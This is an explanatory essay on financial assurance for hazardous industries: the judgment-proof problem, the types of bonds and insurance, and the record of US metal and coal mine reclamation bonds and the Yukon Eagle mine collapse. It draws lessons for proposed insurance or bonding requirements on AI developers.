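# Financial assurance, bonding and compulsory insurance for hazardous industries: the record, and what it suggests for AI developers

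## What financial assurance is and why liability alone is not enough

Financial assurance is proof, required in advance, that money will be available for cleanup or compensation. In the United States, a company generally has to provide it before it opens a mine, drills a well, runs a landfill, carries oil by sea or operates a nuclear reactor. Regulators also call it financial responsibility, and the mining and oil industries usually call it bonding. The company may deposit cash, buy insurance, get a guarantee from a bank or surety company, or show that its own balance sheet is strong enough. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) notes that California required bonds for plugging oil wells as early as 1931.

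Writers on AI policy have proposed the same tools for companies that develop advanced AI systems: compulsory insurance, bonds, or reserves against future harm. Older industries have used these tools for decades, and in many cases someone has since compared the sum set aside with the actual cost.

American law already makes polluters liable for most of the damage they do, but liability is worth little against a company that has no money or no longer exists. About 60,000 American firms a year declared bankruptcy in the two decades before Boyd wrote. Bankruptcy law halts most claims against the debtor, and environmental claims generally get no priority over those of other creditors. A company can also wind itself up before the harm comes to light. Whoever buys a whole business usually inherits its liabilities, but an owner who sells the assets piecemeal or runs them down can leave nobody to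 sue. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked at 40 landfill companies with a net worth of $1 million to $10 million and found that the estimated obligations of 37 exceeded their net worth.

### The judgment-proof firm

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Its victims may go uncompensated, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such a party also has too little reason to prevent the harm.

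Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $300,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $1 million a year to $500,000, so it is worth its cost to society. But if the company that owns the plant has only $10 million in assets, that is the most it can lose in an accident. The precaution would reduce the company's own expected loss from $100,000 a year to $50,000, so the company has no financial reason to spend $300,000 on it.

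The company will buy the precaution only if the reduction in probability, multiplied by what it has at stake, exceeds the cost. With these numbers, it must have more than $300,000 ÷ 0.005, or $60 million, at stake. Even a substantial company, worth $50 million, would decline.

Besides taking too little care, a company with limited assets may run a plant that nobody should run at all. With the precaution in place, the plant costs society $800,000 a year ($300,000 for the precaution and $500,000 in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it brings in more than that. The $10 million company, taking no precaution, faces an expected loss of only $100,000 a year, so it will keep open a plant that earns $200,000. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

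The numbers above assume strict liability, under which the company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. If a court would accept the precaution as due care, buying it removes all of the company's expected liability instead of half, and the $60 million threshold drops to $30 million. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule leads some firms to take proper care when strict liability would not. Firms with very few assets still take too little care.

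Companies that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause have good reason not to insure voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 faces a possible $100,000 judgment, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. On those terms, a risk-neutral owner buys no cover, and a risk-averse owner buys none below some critical level of wealth. The firms least able to pay are therefore also the least likely to insure, which is the basic argument for making insurance compulsory.

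### Choosing to have little to lose

In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm's assets are given, but in practice its owners have some control over them. Boyd lists several ways a firm can keep assets out of reach of future claims: paying out its earnings instead of retaining them, avoiding mergers with its suppliers, or moving wealth overseas.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether large companies in the United States were avoiding liability by handing dangerous stages of production to small separate firms with little to lose. They studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, where the damages are large and the delay gives a firm plenty of time to reorganise. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967, before courts routinely applied strict liability to such injuries, and 1980, when firms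 had come to expect it. According to Boyd's summary, they related the formation of small corporations to the riskiness of each industry, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

That is a very large effect, and it probably deserves some caution. Comparing industries by risk helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that small business was growing everywhere for unrelated reasons. It is less able to rule out the effect of the safety and environmental regulations of the 1970s, which also fell most heavily on dangerous industries and which small firms may have found easier to escape. In a book chapter on the same research, Ringleb and Wiggins suggest only that divestiture "may be a significant problem". The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. If the estimate is even roughly right,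 raising liability without also requiring assurance will partly defeat itself, because some of the risk will move to companies that cannot pay.

### When insurance restores the incentive

Suppose the law forces the $10 million company to insure for the full $100 million. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $1 million a year without the precaution and $500,000 with it. If the insurer can see whether the precaution is in place and charges accordingly, the company will spend $300,000 on the precaution to save $500,000 in premiums. It then takes as much care as a company with $100 million to lose, although it has only $10 million. It also has to earn enough to cover the premium, so the plant that ought not to exist closes.

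All of this depends on the premium reflecting how careful the company is. If the insurer cannot tell careful clients from careless ones, the company pays the same premium either way, and the $300,000 it spends on the precaution benefits the insurer. The weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

Compulsory insurance can then make matters worse. Suppose a cheaper precaution, costing $40,000, achieved the same cut in risk. The company would have bought it when uninsured, since it had $10 million of its own to protect and stood to save $50,000, but it would not buy it when fully insured at a flat premium. Shavell finds that firms take no care at all when full cover is compulsory and insurers cannot observe care.

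Shavell thought that insurers can check a firm's equipment fairly easily, but not its conduct. An insurer can confirm that a safety device exists, but it will have more trouble finding out how well a utility trains its reactor operators. A utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy might well economise on training or inspections without its insurer ever noticing.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, identified a second form of moral hazard, which comes from the premium. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million judgment will be ruined whether or not they hold $500,000 of cover, so the cover itself does not change what they stand to lose. But if they pay $30,000 for the policy, they have only $170,000 left to lose and slightly less reason to be careful.

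The same paper compares compulsory insurance with a rule that requires anyone engaging in the activity to hold a minimum amount of their own assets. An asset requirement does not weaken the incentive to take care for those who meet it, but it excludes people who could pay for their expected harm but not for the worst case. The best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the insured take, but either may be better when they cannot.

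Boyd is more optimistic about insurers. He argues that banks, sureties and insurers will examine a polluter's operations with more interest than a regulator can, because their own money is at risk. They plausibly have a motive to monitor, but they may lack the ability. A study of Texas oil and gas wells, discussed in the section on wells, directly tests whether assurance changes conduct.

Legislatures may require insurance mainly because it gets victims paid, even when it does nothing for safety. Shavell doubts that this is enough to justify the requirement, because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to injured people. He cites an industry estimate that victims received 42% of what defendants paid out in the American tort system.

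### Bills that must come and bills that may

Financial assurance covers both certain and uncertain costs. When a landfill is full, its owner must cap it, replant it and monitor the groundwater. This is an end-of-life obligation, a duty certain to fall due when a site closes. The owner might also have to pay for a leak into a neighbour's well. This is an accident liability, a duty to pay for harm that may never occur and whose size nobody knows beforehand.

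For end-of-life obligations, Boyd says, the regulator wants a guarantee that somebody will do a known job, usually a bond. For accident liability, it wants insurance. He cautions against drawing the line too sharply, and insurance companies often sell both, but the two products work differently. A surety, the company that issues a bond, expects the operator to do the work, pays only if the operator fails to, and can then claim the money back from the operator. An insurer pays the claims of solvent clients as well as bankrupt ones.

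A surety mostly cares whether its client will go bankrupt, so it charges a simple percentage of the bond. Boyd reproduces a 1994 rate schedule for environmental bonds, under which a $1 million bond cost $12,000, or 1.2%. An insurance premium varies much more with how dangerous the client's operation is. A bond's price is therefore a weak indicator of the operator's environmental care. The operator's incentive to take care comes instead from the surety's right to recover any payout from it, and that incentive lasts only while the operator has assets to recover.

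This distinction matters for AI developers because most of the harm people fear from AI systems may never happen and has no agreed size. The long record of bonds for restoring mines and plugging wells is therefore less directly relevant to the AI proposals than the record of compulsory insurance for tankers and reactors. It is more useful as evidence of how regulators try to secure enough money to pay a fairly predictable bill.

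### The instruments

Most programmes let the operator choose how to provide assurance, and often let it combine several methods. These methods differ in who loses money when the operator defaults and in how quickly the regulator can collect the funds.

| Instrument | Who pays beforehand | Who bears the loss if the operator defaults | How fast the regulator gets money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit or trust fund | The operator, at once or in instalments | The operator, up to the sum paid in; the public beyond it | At once for cash; through the trustee for a trust |
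| Letter of credit | The operator pays a bank a fee and may post collateral | The bank | Almost at once |
| Surety bond | The operator pays a premium and may post collateral | The surety, which can pursue the operator | After forfeiture, and later if the surety disputes it |
| Insurance | The operator pays a premium | The insurer, within the policy's limits | After a claim, and sometimes after a lawsuit |
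| Self-bond or corporate guarantee | Nobody | The public, if the operator or guarantor cannot pay | Slowly, in competition with other creditors |
| Bond pool | Many operators, through fees | The pool's members, then the public if it runs dry | Quickly, while the pool has money |

Cash is the safest of these for the public and the most burdensome for the operator, which cannot use the money for anything else. A trust fund eases the burden by letting the operator pay in over several years, but operators sometimes fail before they finish paying. EPA's inspector general found a significant number of hazardous waste facilities that had gone out of business or into bankruptcy with their trust funds only partly paid in.

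A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the regulator in stated circumstances, such as the operator's failure to restore a site. It usually runs for a year and renews automatically. If it is drafted properly, the regulator can draw the money when the bank declines to renew and the operator has not found a replacement. Boyd points out that it also gives the regulator a legal advantage. The regulator can take the money and leave the polluter to show that it owed nothing, whereas without assurance the regulator must prove that the polluter owes money and then collect it.

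Surety bonds depend on the surety staying solvent. American programmes generally accept bonds only from companies that the US Treasury has approved, and in 2000 the Treasury withdrew its approval from Frontier Insurance Company, a major supplier of environmental bonds. Most of Frontier's customers found another surety. The waste company Safety-Kleen, which had relied on Frontier for about half of its assurance, filed for bankruptcy that year and missed three deadlines for replacing the bonds. EPA could have ordered its sites to close, but that would have cut off the income that might have paid for the cleanup. The episode is a problem for the whole approach, because a bond matters most when the operator is in financial trouble, and no new surety will write a bond for an operator in that position.

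Insurance can fail to cover a harm because of how the policy is worded. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force, which is a serious gap when pollution takes decades to surface. An "occurrence" policy covers events during its term no matter when the claim is made, but insurers prefer not to sell it. Exclusions can remove the costs the regulator wanted covered. Some operators also insure with a captive, an insurer owned by the operator or its corporate group, which is likely to be weakest when its parent fails.

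A self-bond is an operator's own promise to pay, accepted because of its financial strength, and a corporate guarantee is a similar promise by a parent or affiliate. Companies like them because, as Boyd wrote in the magazine Resources, "if they pass the test, assurance is free." The test is usually a credit rating or a set of accounting ratios, and either can go out of date quickly. Dow Corning had an AA rating in 1994 and was bankrupt in 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants that had nothing to do with the Michigan waste facility it had vouched for. Under the federal hazardous waste rules that Boyd describes, a company that stops qualifying need not report it until 90 days after the end of its financial year, and then has another 120 days to find a substitute. A company whose finances collapse in February could comply with those rules and still have no valid assurance well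 into the following year.

A bond pool is a common fund that many operators pay into and that covers the sites of those who default. It admits small firms that no surety would accept, and it spreads the cost of a single failure across its members. Unless fees vary with risk, careful members subsidise careless ones. Boyd makes the same complaint about the state funds that covered leaking underground petrol tanks, which were financed by fuel taxes that were the same for good tanks and bad ones. He also thought the funds had crowded out private insurers, who would have monitored the tanks more closely. A pool is also vulnerable to a bad year for the industry, when many operators can default at once.

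### How large the sum should be

Boyd's rule is that the assured sum, the amount of money that the assurance guarantees, should equal the cost of restoring the site if that cost is known. A smaller sum leaves the public to pay the difference, and a larger one ties up capital for no benefit. If the cost could fall within a range, the sum should be the top of that range, which Boyd calls the "maximum realistic environmental cost". The operator need not set aside that much cash, since it can insure for it, and money set aside now for a distant bill can grow in the meantime.

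The company's own calculation matches society's for every precaution it might consider only if the full $100 million is at stake. In the example of the plant, $60 million was enough to make the company buy the $300,000 precaution. But a precaution that cost $450,000 and reduced the risk by the same amount would also be worth having, and the company would buy it only with at least $90 million at stake. Having less than $100 million at stake would also leave victims short after the worst accident.

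Shavell's later work qualifies the rule by arguing that a lower requirement can be better when people cannot afford the premium for full cover but their activity would do more good than harm. Shavell thinks this matters less for companies, which can borrow against their expected profits, so he favours compulsory full cover for them, provided that insurers can observe how much care they take. If insurers cannot, the case for full cover is weaker for companies too. Shavell and Boyd disagree about incentives, but perhaps less about policy, because Boyd also has compensation in mind.

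The harder, practical difficulty is that nobody knows the maximum realistic cost of a tanker running aground until they know where it will happen, what it will be carrying and what the weather will be like. Regulators therefore use formulas based on tonnage or acreage, or estimates that operators prepare themselves and have an incentive to keep low. Each programme ends up with a finite figure, even where the possible damage has no real upper limit.

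The coverage ratio, which is the assured sum divided by the cost that actually arose, is a convenient measure of whether the assured sum was large enough. A $10 million policy against a $100 million accident gives a ratio of 0.1. A ratio below one costs the public nothing if the operator is solvent and pays the rest. The public may still have to pay when the ratio is one, if the surety has failed or the policy excludes the claim. For accidents, a sum set at the maximum realistic cost will exceed the cost of nearly every accident that happens. A long run of high ratios is therefore consistent with an adequate requirement, but also with an inadequate one if the worst case has not yet occurred.

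## Metal mines: reclamation bonds on western US land

Much of the gold, silver and copper in the western United States lies under federal land, and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Department of the Interior, manages more of that land than any other agency. These metals are called hardrock minerals, a category that excludes coal, oil and gravel. Companies that mine them on federal land have an end-of-life obligation to the government called reclamation, which usually means reshaping slopes, removing buildings, capping and replanting waste heaps and, at some sites, treating polluted water.

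Rules that took effect in 1981 let BLM demand a bond from larger operations, but it rarely did, according to *Hardrock Mining* (2005), a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1990 BLM began to require assurance from all larger operations, usually at a flat $1,000 an acre for exploration and $2,000 an acre for mining. Operators with a record of breaking the rules had to cover the full estimated cost of reclamation, and so did mines that used leaching, in which the operator trickles cyanide or acid through ore to dissolve the metal. Since 2001, everyone who causes more than negligible disturbance has had to cover the full estimate.

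Some early evidence suggests that bonds made operators more likely to clean up. *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (Tawil, 2003), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, cites a 1986 audit that found about 40% of 246 sampled sites on BLM land unreclaimed, at a time when BLM seldom asked for a bond. The Forest Service had required assurance since 1974, and GAO's *Federal Land Management* (1987) found that operators had reclaimed, or had started to reclaim, most of the bonded Forest Service sites where work had stopped. The comparison is rough because the two agencies oversee different land and different mines.

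### From estimate to forfeiture

Before breaking ground, the operator sends BLM a reclamation plan and the first estimate of its cost. The operator must price the work as if BLM had hired an outside contractor, because BLM would have to do so after a default. The National Research Council's *Hardrock Mining on Federal Lands* (1999) describes the usual calculation, which uses local rental rates for earthmoving equipment, fuel costs, hourly wages, seed prices, and the speed at which each machine moves material, as listed in a manufacturer's handbook.

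The cost estimate must also include the government's own expenses. BLM's guidance at the time of the 2005 survey put contract administration at 6% to 10% of the cost of the work, and indirect costs at 21% of the administration figure. Together, these would add between $726,000 and $1.21 million to a $10 million job. The estimate must also cover keeping the site stable while BLM finds a contractor.

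BLM field staff check the cost estimate and set the bond amount, but they rely mostly on figures from the operator, which benefits from a low estimate. Officials in Nevada told GAO about an operator that had deliberately understated its costs by assuming it would use very large, efficient machines that it did not have in the state. The inexperienced BLM staff who reviewed the estimate missed the understatement.

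The operator then chooses an instrument. BLM accepts surety bonds from Treasury-approved companies, letters of credit, cash, highly rated securities, certain insurance policies and membership of an approved state bond pool. Work cannot begin until the assurance is in place. BLM's policy is to review the estimate every two years for exploration on five acres or less and every three years for larger operations. If the expected cost has risen, the operator must increase the assurance.

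The agency can release a bond in stages. Once an operator has finished regrading, for example, the agency can release the part of the bond set aside for that work and keep the rest until the vegetation is established.

If the operator fails to do the work, BLM must first tell it how to avoid forfeiture. The operator can sign an agreement to finish on a schedule, find someone else who can do so, or get permission for the surety to take over. Otherwise BLM makes a claim on the assurance, and the provider can pay the guaranteed amount or do the work itself.

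BLM can be in a weak position at this stage. Frontier, the insurer whose troubles left Safety-Kleen without bonds, had also guaranteed reclamation of the Olinghouse gold mine in Nevada for $1.8 million. After the mine's owner and then Frontier became insolvent, BLM could either wait for the courts or accept Frontier's offer. It let Frontier hire contractors, who did most of the reclamation for $850,650, and released Frontier from its remaining obligation. BLM estimated that at least 86% of the work was done, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever finish the rest.

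### Summitville and the end of corporate guarantees

The Summitville mine in Colorado became the standard example of an operator leaving the public with the bill after its owner, Galactic Resources, abandoned it in 1993. Acid water and leaking cyanide solution threatened the Alamosa River, and the mine was added to Superfund, the federal programme for the worst hazardous waste sites. Tawil reported cleanup estimates of $150 million to $180 million and thought the public might eventually pay well over $100 million. If so, the coverage ratio, meaning the share of the cleanup cost met by the assurance and money recovered from the owners, would be below 0.45 even at the higher estimate.

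Tawil lists Galactic among the bankrupt companies that had relied on corporate guarantees, and says those bankruptcies led BLM to stop accepting new guarantees in January 2001. Companies could keep existing guarantees but not increase or transfer them. In July 2004, corporate guarantees still made up $204 million of the assurance on BLM land, almost a quarter of the total, and nearly all of that $204 million was in Nevada. When GAO asked BLM's state offices how well each instrument protected the government, Nevada's office rated corporate guarantees "not effective" and Wyoming's rated them "very effective", although no operator in Wyoming had yet defaulted on one.

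The office in Nevada had learned that corporate guarantees can fail from Arimetco, a copper company that filed for bankruptcy in 1997. Arimetco had backed three mines partly with corporate guarantees totalling $4.2 million, all of which became worthless. It was the only company to default on such a guarantee in the ten years that Nevada had accepted them. Coal regulators continued to accept a similar instrument, the self-bond, and the consequences were much larger.

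### What GAO found in 2004

GAO's 2005 survey is the best evidence on how these bonds performed. In July 2004, BLM counted about 2,500 hardrock operations with assurance worth about $837 million. It also identified 48 operations that had closed since it began requiring assurance and whose operators had not reclaimed the land. Bankruptcy was the main reason in 30 cases. BLM had estimated reclamation costs for 43 of the 48, totalling $136 million. Assurance had paid or still guaranteed $69 million of that, and government agencies and one bankrupt operator had contributed $10.6 million, which left $56.4 million unfunded.

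The overall coverage ratio was about 0.51, but three mines accounted for most of the shortfall. The table is calculated from GAO's figures and leaves out assurance that had lost its value.

| Operations | Assurance still good | Latest cost estimate | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zortman-Landusky, Montana | $57.8 million | $85.2 million | 0.68 |
| Paradise Peak, Nevada | $1.2 million | $21.2 million | 0.05 |
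| MacArthur, Nevada | $47,000 | $17.0 million | 0.003 |
| The other 40 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | 0.80 |
| All 43 | $69.0 million | $136.0 million | 0.51 |

The 0.80 for the smaller operations is probably too high, because many of their estimates were years out of date. The MacArthur figure depends on whether one counts the leach heaps on the neighbouring Yerington mine, where Arimetco had hauled MacArthur's ore. Those heaps account for about $15.5 million of the cost. Without them the ratio would be about 0.03, which is still very low.

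Assurance fell short at 25 of the 48 operations. Ten had none, sometimes because BLM's staff were too busy to pursue the operator. At two, the only problem was that a provider had gone bankrupt. At the other 13, the assurance was less than the latest estimate of reclamation costs. These 13 accounted for $63.7 million of the gap, compared with $5.2 million lost through failed guarantors and sureties.

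At Paradise Peak, the corporate guarantee did not pay in full and the reclamation estimate was too low. Arimetco estimated the cost at $5.5 million in 1995 and provided $4.6 million of assurance, three-quarters of it a corporate guarantee. The later estimate was $21.2 million, partly because the first had left out work such as reclaiming the collection ponds. Even if the guarantee had paid in full, the assurance would have covered only 22% of the later estimate. Banning corporate guarantees was sensible, but the low estimate was the larger problem.

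BLM had revised the estimates for 16 of these mines after they closed. Twelve went up, by about 47% in total, and two went down. All 48 operations failed, so this doesn't show that estimates for hardrock mines in general are too low by that much. An operator whose cleanup costs far more than its bond has more reason to walk away, which would make underestimates more common among failed mines. The underestimates still matter, because the public has to pay for the mines that fail.

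### Zortman-Landusky and the cost of treating water for ever

The Zortman-Landusky mine was the first large open-pit gold mine in the United States to use heap leaching, in which a leaching solution runs through a heap of crushed ore. It began operating under a BLM plan in 1981 and closed in 1999, after its parent company, Pegasus Gold, went bankrupt. The mine had $57.8 million of financial assurance and was much better covered than Arimetco's mines, but the assurance still fell $27.4 million short of the cost of reclamation.

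By GAO's breakdown, sureties had guaranteed $29.6 million of the $36.3 million cost of earthworks, a coverage ratio of 0.82. For water treatment up to 2017, assurance covered $15.9 million of $22 million, or 0.72. For longer-term treatment and monitoring, a trust fund held $12.3 million against a cost of $26.9 million, or 0.46. Coverage was lower for work further in the future, and water accounted for three-quarters of the total shortfall.

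An inspection in the early 1990s found acid draining from the rock. The operator tried to update its reclamation plan, but official reviews and litigation delayed approval until 2002, when it was already bankrupt. The financial assurance increased during those years, but the cost of reclamation rose faster. Federal and state agencies had put in about $7.6 million by July 2004, and the operator's bankruptcy yielded another $1.05 million.

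Acid drainage is particularly hard to insure. Many metal ores contain sulphur minerals, which produce sulphuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid then dissolves metals such as copper, zinc and arsenic out of the rock. It can take years to appear, so the original estimate may not include it, and it is very hard to stop. Tawil notes that 2,000-year-old Roman lead mines are still producing acid.

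Even when everyone expects acid drainage, the sum needed to treat it depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. Suppose treatment costs $1 million a year. To pay for ten years, the regulator needs about $7.7 million today if the money earns 5% a year after inflation, or $9.0 million if it earns 2%. To pay for treatment forever, the regulator needs the annual cost divided by the rate of return, which is $20 million at 5% and $50 million at 2%. Lowering the assumed return from 5% to 2% therefore raises the ten-year sum by about a sixth, but multiplies the perpetual sum by 2.5. Nobody knows what returns or treatment costs will be over the next century.

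A surety bond is also the wrong instrument for long-term treatment, because it guarantees a fixed sum until the regulator releases it, whereas a treatment plant needs a continuing income. Trust funds fit better, because the trustee can keep the capital and spend the earnings. Since 2001 BLM has required a trust fund or something similar where it identifies a need for long-term treatment. The operator of the Cortez gold mine in Nevada planned to make five annual payments, starting in 2005, into a trust meant to cover possible pollution of the mine's pit lake for 250 years. In 2004, trusts still held only $1 million of the $837 million of financial assurance on BLM land.

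### Why the surety companies withdrew

Surety bonds fell from 60% of the assurances that individual hardrock operations filed with BLM in 1999 to 20% in 2002. Bond prices rose by 20% to 500%, according to one broker's analysis that Tawil cites. Sureties told even Newmont and Barrick, the two largest gold producers in North America, that they no longer wanted the business.

Most of the surety industry's trouble began outside mining. Insurers had plenty of capital in the 1990s and competed for business by relaxing their standards. They guaranteed construction projects by developers with weak finances and began selling bonds that protected investors against corporate default. The recession of 2001 followed, with a record number of bankruptcies among listed companies. One analyst put the industry's exposure to the collapse of the energy company Enron at nearly $2.5 billion. Industry losses rose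 from about 26% of premiums in 1998 to 82.5% in 2001.

Losses on most reclamation bonds were 34.5% of premiums in 2001, less than half the rate for the surety industry as a whole. But sureties that had lost capital had to choose where to use the rest, and reclamation bonds were only about 1% of the surety business. Most surety contracts end within three to five years, while a mine's bond can stay in force for 30 or 40 years, and the surety cannot cancel it once issued. If acid drainage appears, the regulator can refuse to release the bond at all. Low metal prices had also bankrupted several mining companies.

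Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, made matters worse. In the late 1990s they took on more than 80% of sureties' risk for 10% to 20% of the premium. After heavy losses and the September 11 attacks, many raised prices or left the market. In August 2002, members of the sureties' trade association reported that reinsurance capacity for reclamation bonds had fallen by 90% to 100%.

Mining companies asked the government to accept corporate guarantees again, or to make more use of bond pools and trusts that they could pay into gradually. Tawil objected that all three would move risk to taxpayers, and expected sureties to return to the market as they rebuilt their capital. She was more sympathetic to splitting the obligation, with sureties covering short, predictable work such as regrading and some other instrument covering water treatment.

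The episode casts some doubt on Boyd's hope that private guarantors will monitor operators closely. Sureties may well have been watching the mines, but they withdrew largely because of losses on construction projects and corporate debt. A compulsory scheme that relies on private cover can run short of it for reasons unrelated to the industry it regulates.

### Totals since then

By October 2017 BLM held over $3 billion in financial assurance for 1,425 operations, according to GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019). Only 54 of them had less than BLM estimated they needed, by a combined $11 million. This is a large improvement in collection, but it doesn't show whether BLM's estimates were adequate, and most of the shortfall in 2004 came from estimates that were too low or out of date.

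The Forest Service held $251 million in financial assurance for 567 operations in November 2018. GAO could not tell whether this was enough, because the current estimates of reclamation costs were in more than 500 paper files across 14 states. Both agencies have since changed their records as GAO recommended. EPA considered a separate assurance requirement for hardrock mines under the Superfund law but abandoned it.

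GAO found that federal agencies spent about $2.9 billion on abandoned hardrock mines in fiscal years 2008 to 2017, and that private parties such as former owners reimbursed about $1 billion. Many of these mines closed before anyone required a bond, so the spending is better evidence of the cost of having no assurance than of how well assurance works.

### The Eagle mine: a closure bond spent on an accident

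Part of the heap-leach facility at the Eagle gold mine in Yukon, Canada, collapsed on 24 June 2024, while the mine was operating. About two million tonnes of ore and water containing cyanide escaped, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ontario court approves $140-million sale of Eagle Gold Mine* (2026). Within weeks a court put the owner, Victoria Gold, into receivership, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers took over the site.

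Yukon held security to cover the mine's closure, and its size had been in dispute for two years. In June 2022 the Yukon Water Board raised it from C$30.7 million to C$104.9 million, after rejecting the company's closure plan because of its water treatment and its inflation calculations. Victoria Gold challenged the increase in court (Radio Canada International, *Victoria Gold takes Yukon Water Board to court over $74M increase*). The Whitehorse Daily Star reported that the territorial government set a different figure ten days after the board's decision. A judge later paused part of the increase.

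The government probably ended up holding close to the larger sum. By October 2025 it had provided about 175 million dollars for the cleanup, around 60% of it from the security, according to the news site Mugglehead. (Mugglehead gives the figures in US dollars, but they are probably Canadian, because the loan limit it quotes matches the one the government gives in Canadian dollars.) That implies security of about C$105 million and a coverage ratio of 0.6 so far. With the original C$30.7 million, the ratio would have been below 0.2.

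The ratio will fall as spending continues. In December 2024, The Northern Miner's *Court approves $105M borrowing to fund Yukon Eagle mine cleanup* put the cleanup cost at C$100 million to C$150 million. Four months later, a court let the receiver borrow up to C$220 million from the territory, a limit that also covers receivership expenses. If the receiver spends all of it, the ratio will drop to 0.48. The receiver has also sold royalties on the mine for C$55 million, partly to pay for work at the site.

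The security was held as surety bonds, and these worked: the Government of Yukon was drawing on them within six months of the collapse. But regulators had sized the bonds for an orderly closure, and the money spent on the accident is no longer available for the closure the mine will still need. Even a bond set at the full cost of reclamation would leave the same gap at any mine that has a serious accident before it shuts, unless the operator also carries insurance.

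In this case a buyer may fill the gap. On 2 December 2026 a court approved the sale of the mine to Boroo, a Singapore company, for C$140 million. Under the terms in the Government of Yukon's *Agreement reached for sale of Eagle Gold Mine* (2026), Boroo will provide C$104 million of new security immediately after the sale closes, and the territory is first in line to be repaid from the sale price. But only C$40 million is due by closing, with another C$50 million due when Boroo gets the permits to restart and the last C$50 million when it reaches commercial production. If the mine never reopens, the C$40 million will not cover even the roughly C$70 million the territory had put in beyond the security by October 2025.

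## Coal mines: self-bonds, bond pools and the failure of many firms at once

A separate federal law, the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, governs coal mines in the United States on both private and public land. Before the Act, companies left large areas of mined land unrestored. By September 2017, about $3.9 billion had been spent repairing those old sites, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

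Under the Act, a company needs a permit to mine and must submit a reclamation plan to get one. It must usually return the land to roughly its original shape, leave no exposed cliffs or heaps of waste rock, and show that new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry areas. It must also provide enough financial assurance for the regulator to carry out the plan if the company does not. Most coal states run their own programmes, supervised by the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE).

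The standard assurance is a full-cost bond, in which a surety or the company's own collateral guarantees the whole estimated cost of reclamation. A state can instead set up a bond pool, where each company posts a smaller bond and pays into a common fund, usually through a fee on each ton of coal. A state can also accept self-bonds, which are backed by the company's own finances. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) compared coal with metal mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that federal rules allowed self-bonds only for coal.

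### How well ordinary bonds have covered the cost

The early bonds were far too small. According to figures from a 1986 congressional hearing, reclamation in Pennsylvania cost about $6,200 an acre and the average bond was $730, or 12% of the cost. In West Virginia the cost was $2,500 and the average bond was $1,100, or 44%.

Federal pressure later improved the estimates. In 2010 OSMRE reviewed 23 states, and in ten it found at least one permit whose bond it could not confirm was adequate. Kentucky, for example, had left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the site. When Kentucky's proposed correction was too small, OSMRE began to revoke the state's authority over bonding, and Kentucky raised its minimum bonds. Pennsylvania recalculated the bonds for all its mines and by 2017 had collected the extra money from all but two.

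Between July 2007 and June 2016, regulators collected more than 450 bonds from companies that had not finished reclamation. Excluding bond pools, GAO found that the money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%. Regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the other 26%. Among the cases they had determined, about 70% of bonds were sufficient, a better record than that of the failed metal mines in GAO's 2005 survey. But these percentages are based on the number of bonds rather than their dollar value, and GAO did not examine the size of the shortfalls. The undetermined cases may well include the most difficult sites.

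The Act bars regulators from approving a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the first bond never includes the cost of treating it. If acid drainage appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the company may have little left. Even a small request can fail at that stage. In 2014 Utah asked a company for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 it had already posted. The company had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never provided the money, although Utah expects the original bond to be enough.

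### The tests for a self-bond

To self-bond, a company needs a history of solvency and continuous operation. It must also have either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country.

Those dollar thresholds are low for a large mining company, so the 25% cap ought to provide most of the protection. But a state may not know about the company's self-bonds in other states. A company with a net worth of $1 billion could give a $250 million self-bond to each of four states. Each state would think the company was within the cap, although it had pledged its entire net worth.

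OSMRE wrote the self-bonding rules in 1983 so that regulators would not have to employ financial experts. The financial tests rely on accounts that can go out of date, and they apply to the company seeking the self-bond, not to its parent. A sound subsidiary can therefore qualify while its parent is in trouble and about to draw on the subsidiary's assets.

### The bankruptcies of Alpha, Arch and Peabody

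U.S. coal production fell from more than a billion tons in 2007 to about half that in 2020. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in 2015, and Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, then the largest private coal producer, filed in 2016. Early, Gorton and colleagues report in *Reclamation Bonds* that Peabody blamed weak demand, cheap natural gas and regulation. Together, the three companies held about $2 billion in self-bonds.

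In 2015 Wyoming found that Alpha failed the tests for self-bonding and told the company to replace a $411 million self-bond with another form of assurance. (GAO gives the sum without naming the company.) Alpha went bankrupt without replacing the bond. The state could have ordered the mines to close, but it judged that reclamation was more likely if they kept earning money.

Wyoming instead agreed not to enforce its order while Alpha restructured its debts, in return for a priority claim of $61 million if the company was liquidated. The claim covered about 15% of the self-bond, and the state would have had to compete with other creditors for the rest. Alpha mined without valid assurance until it replaced the self-bond, about 17 months after the order.

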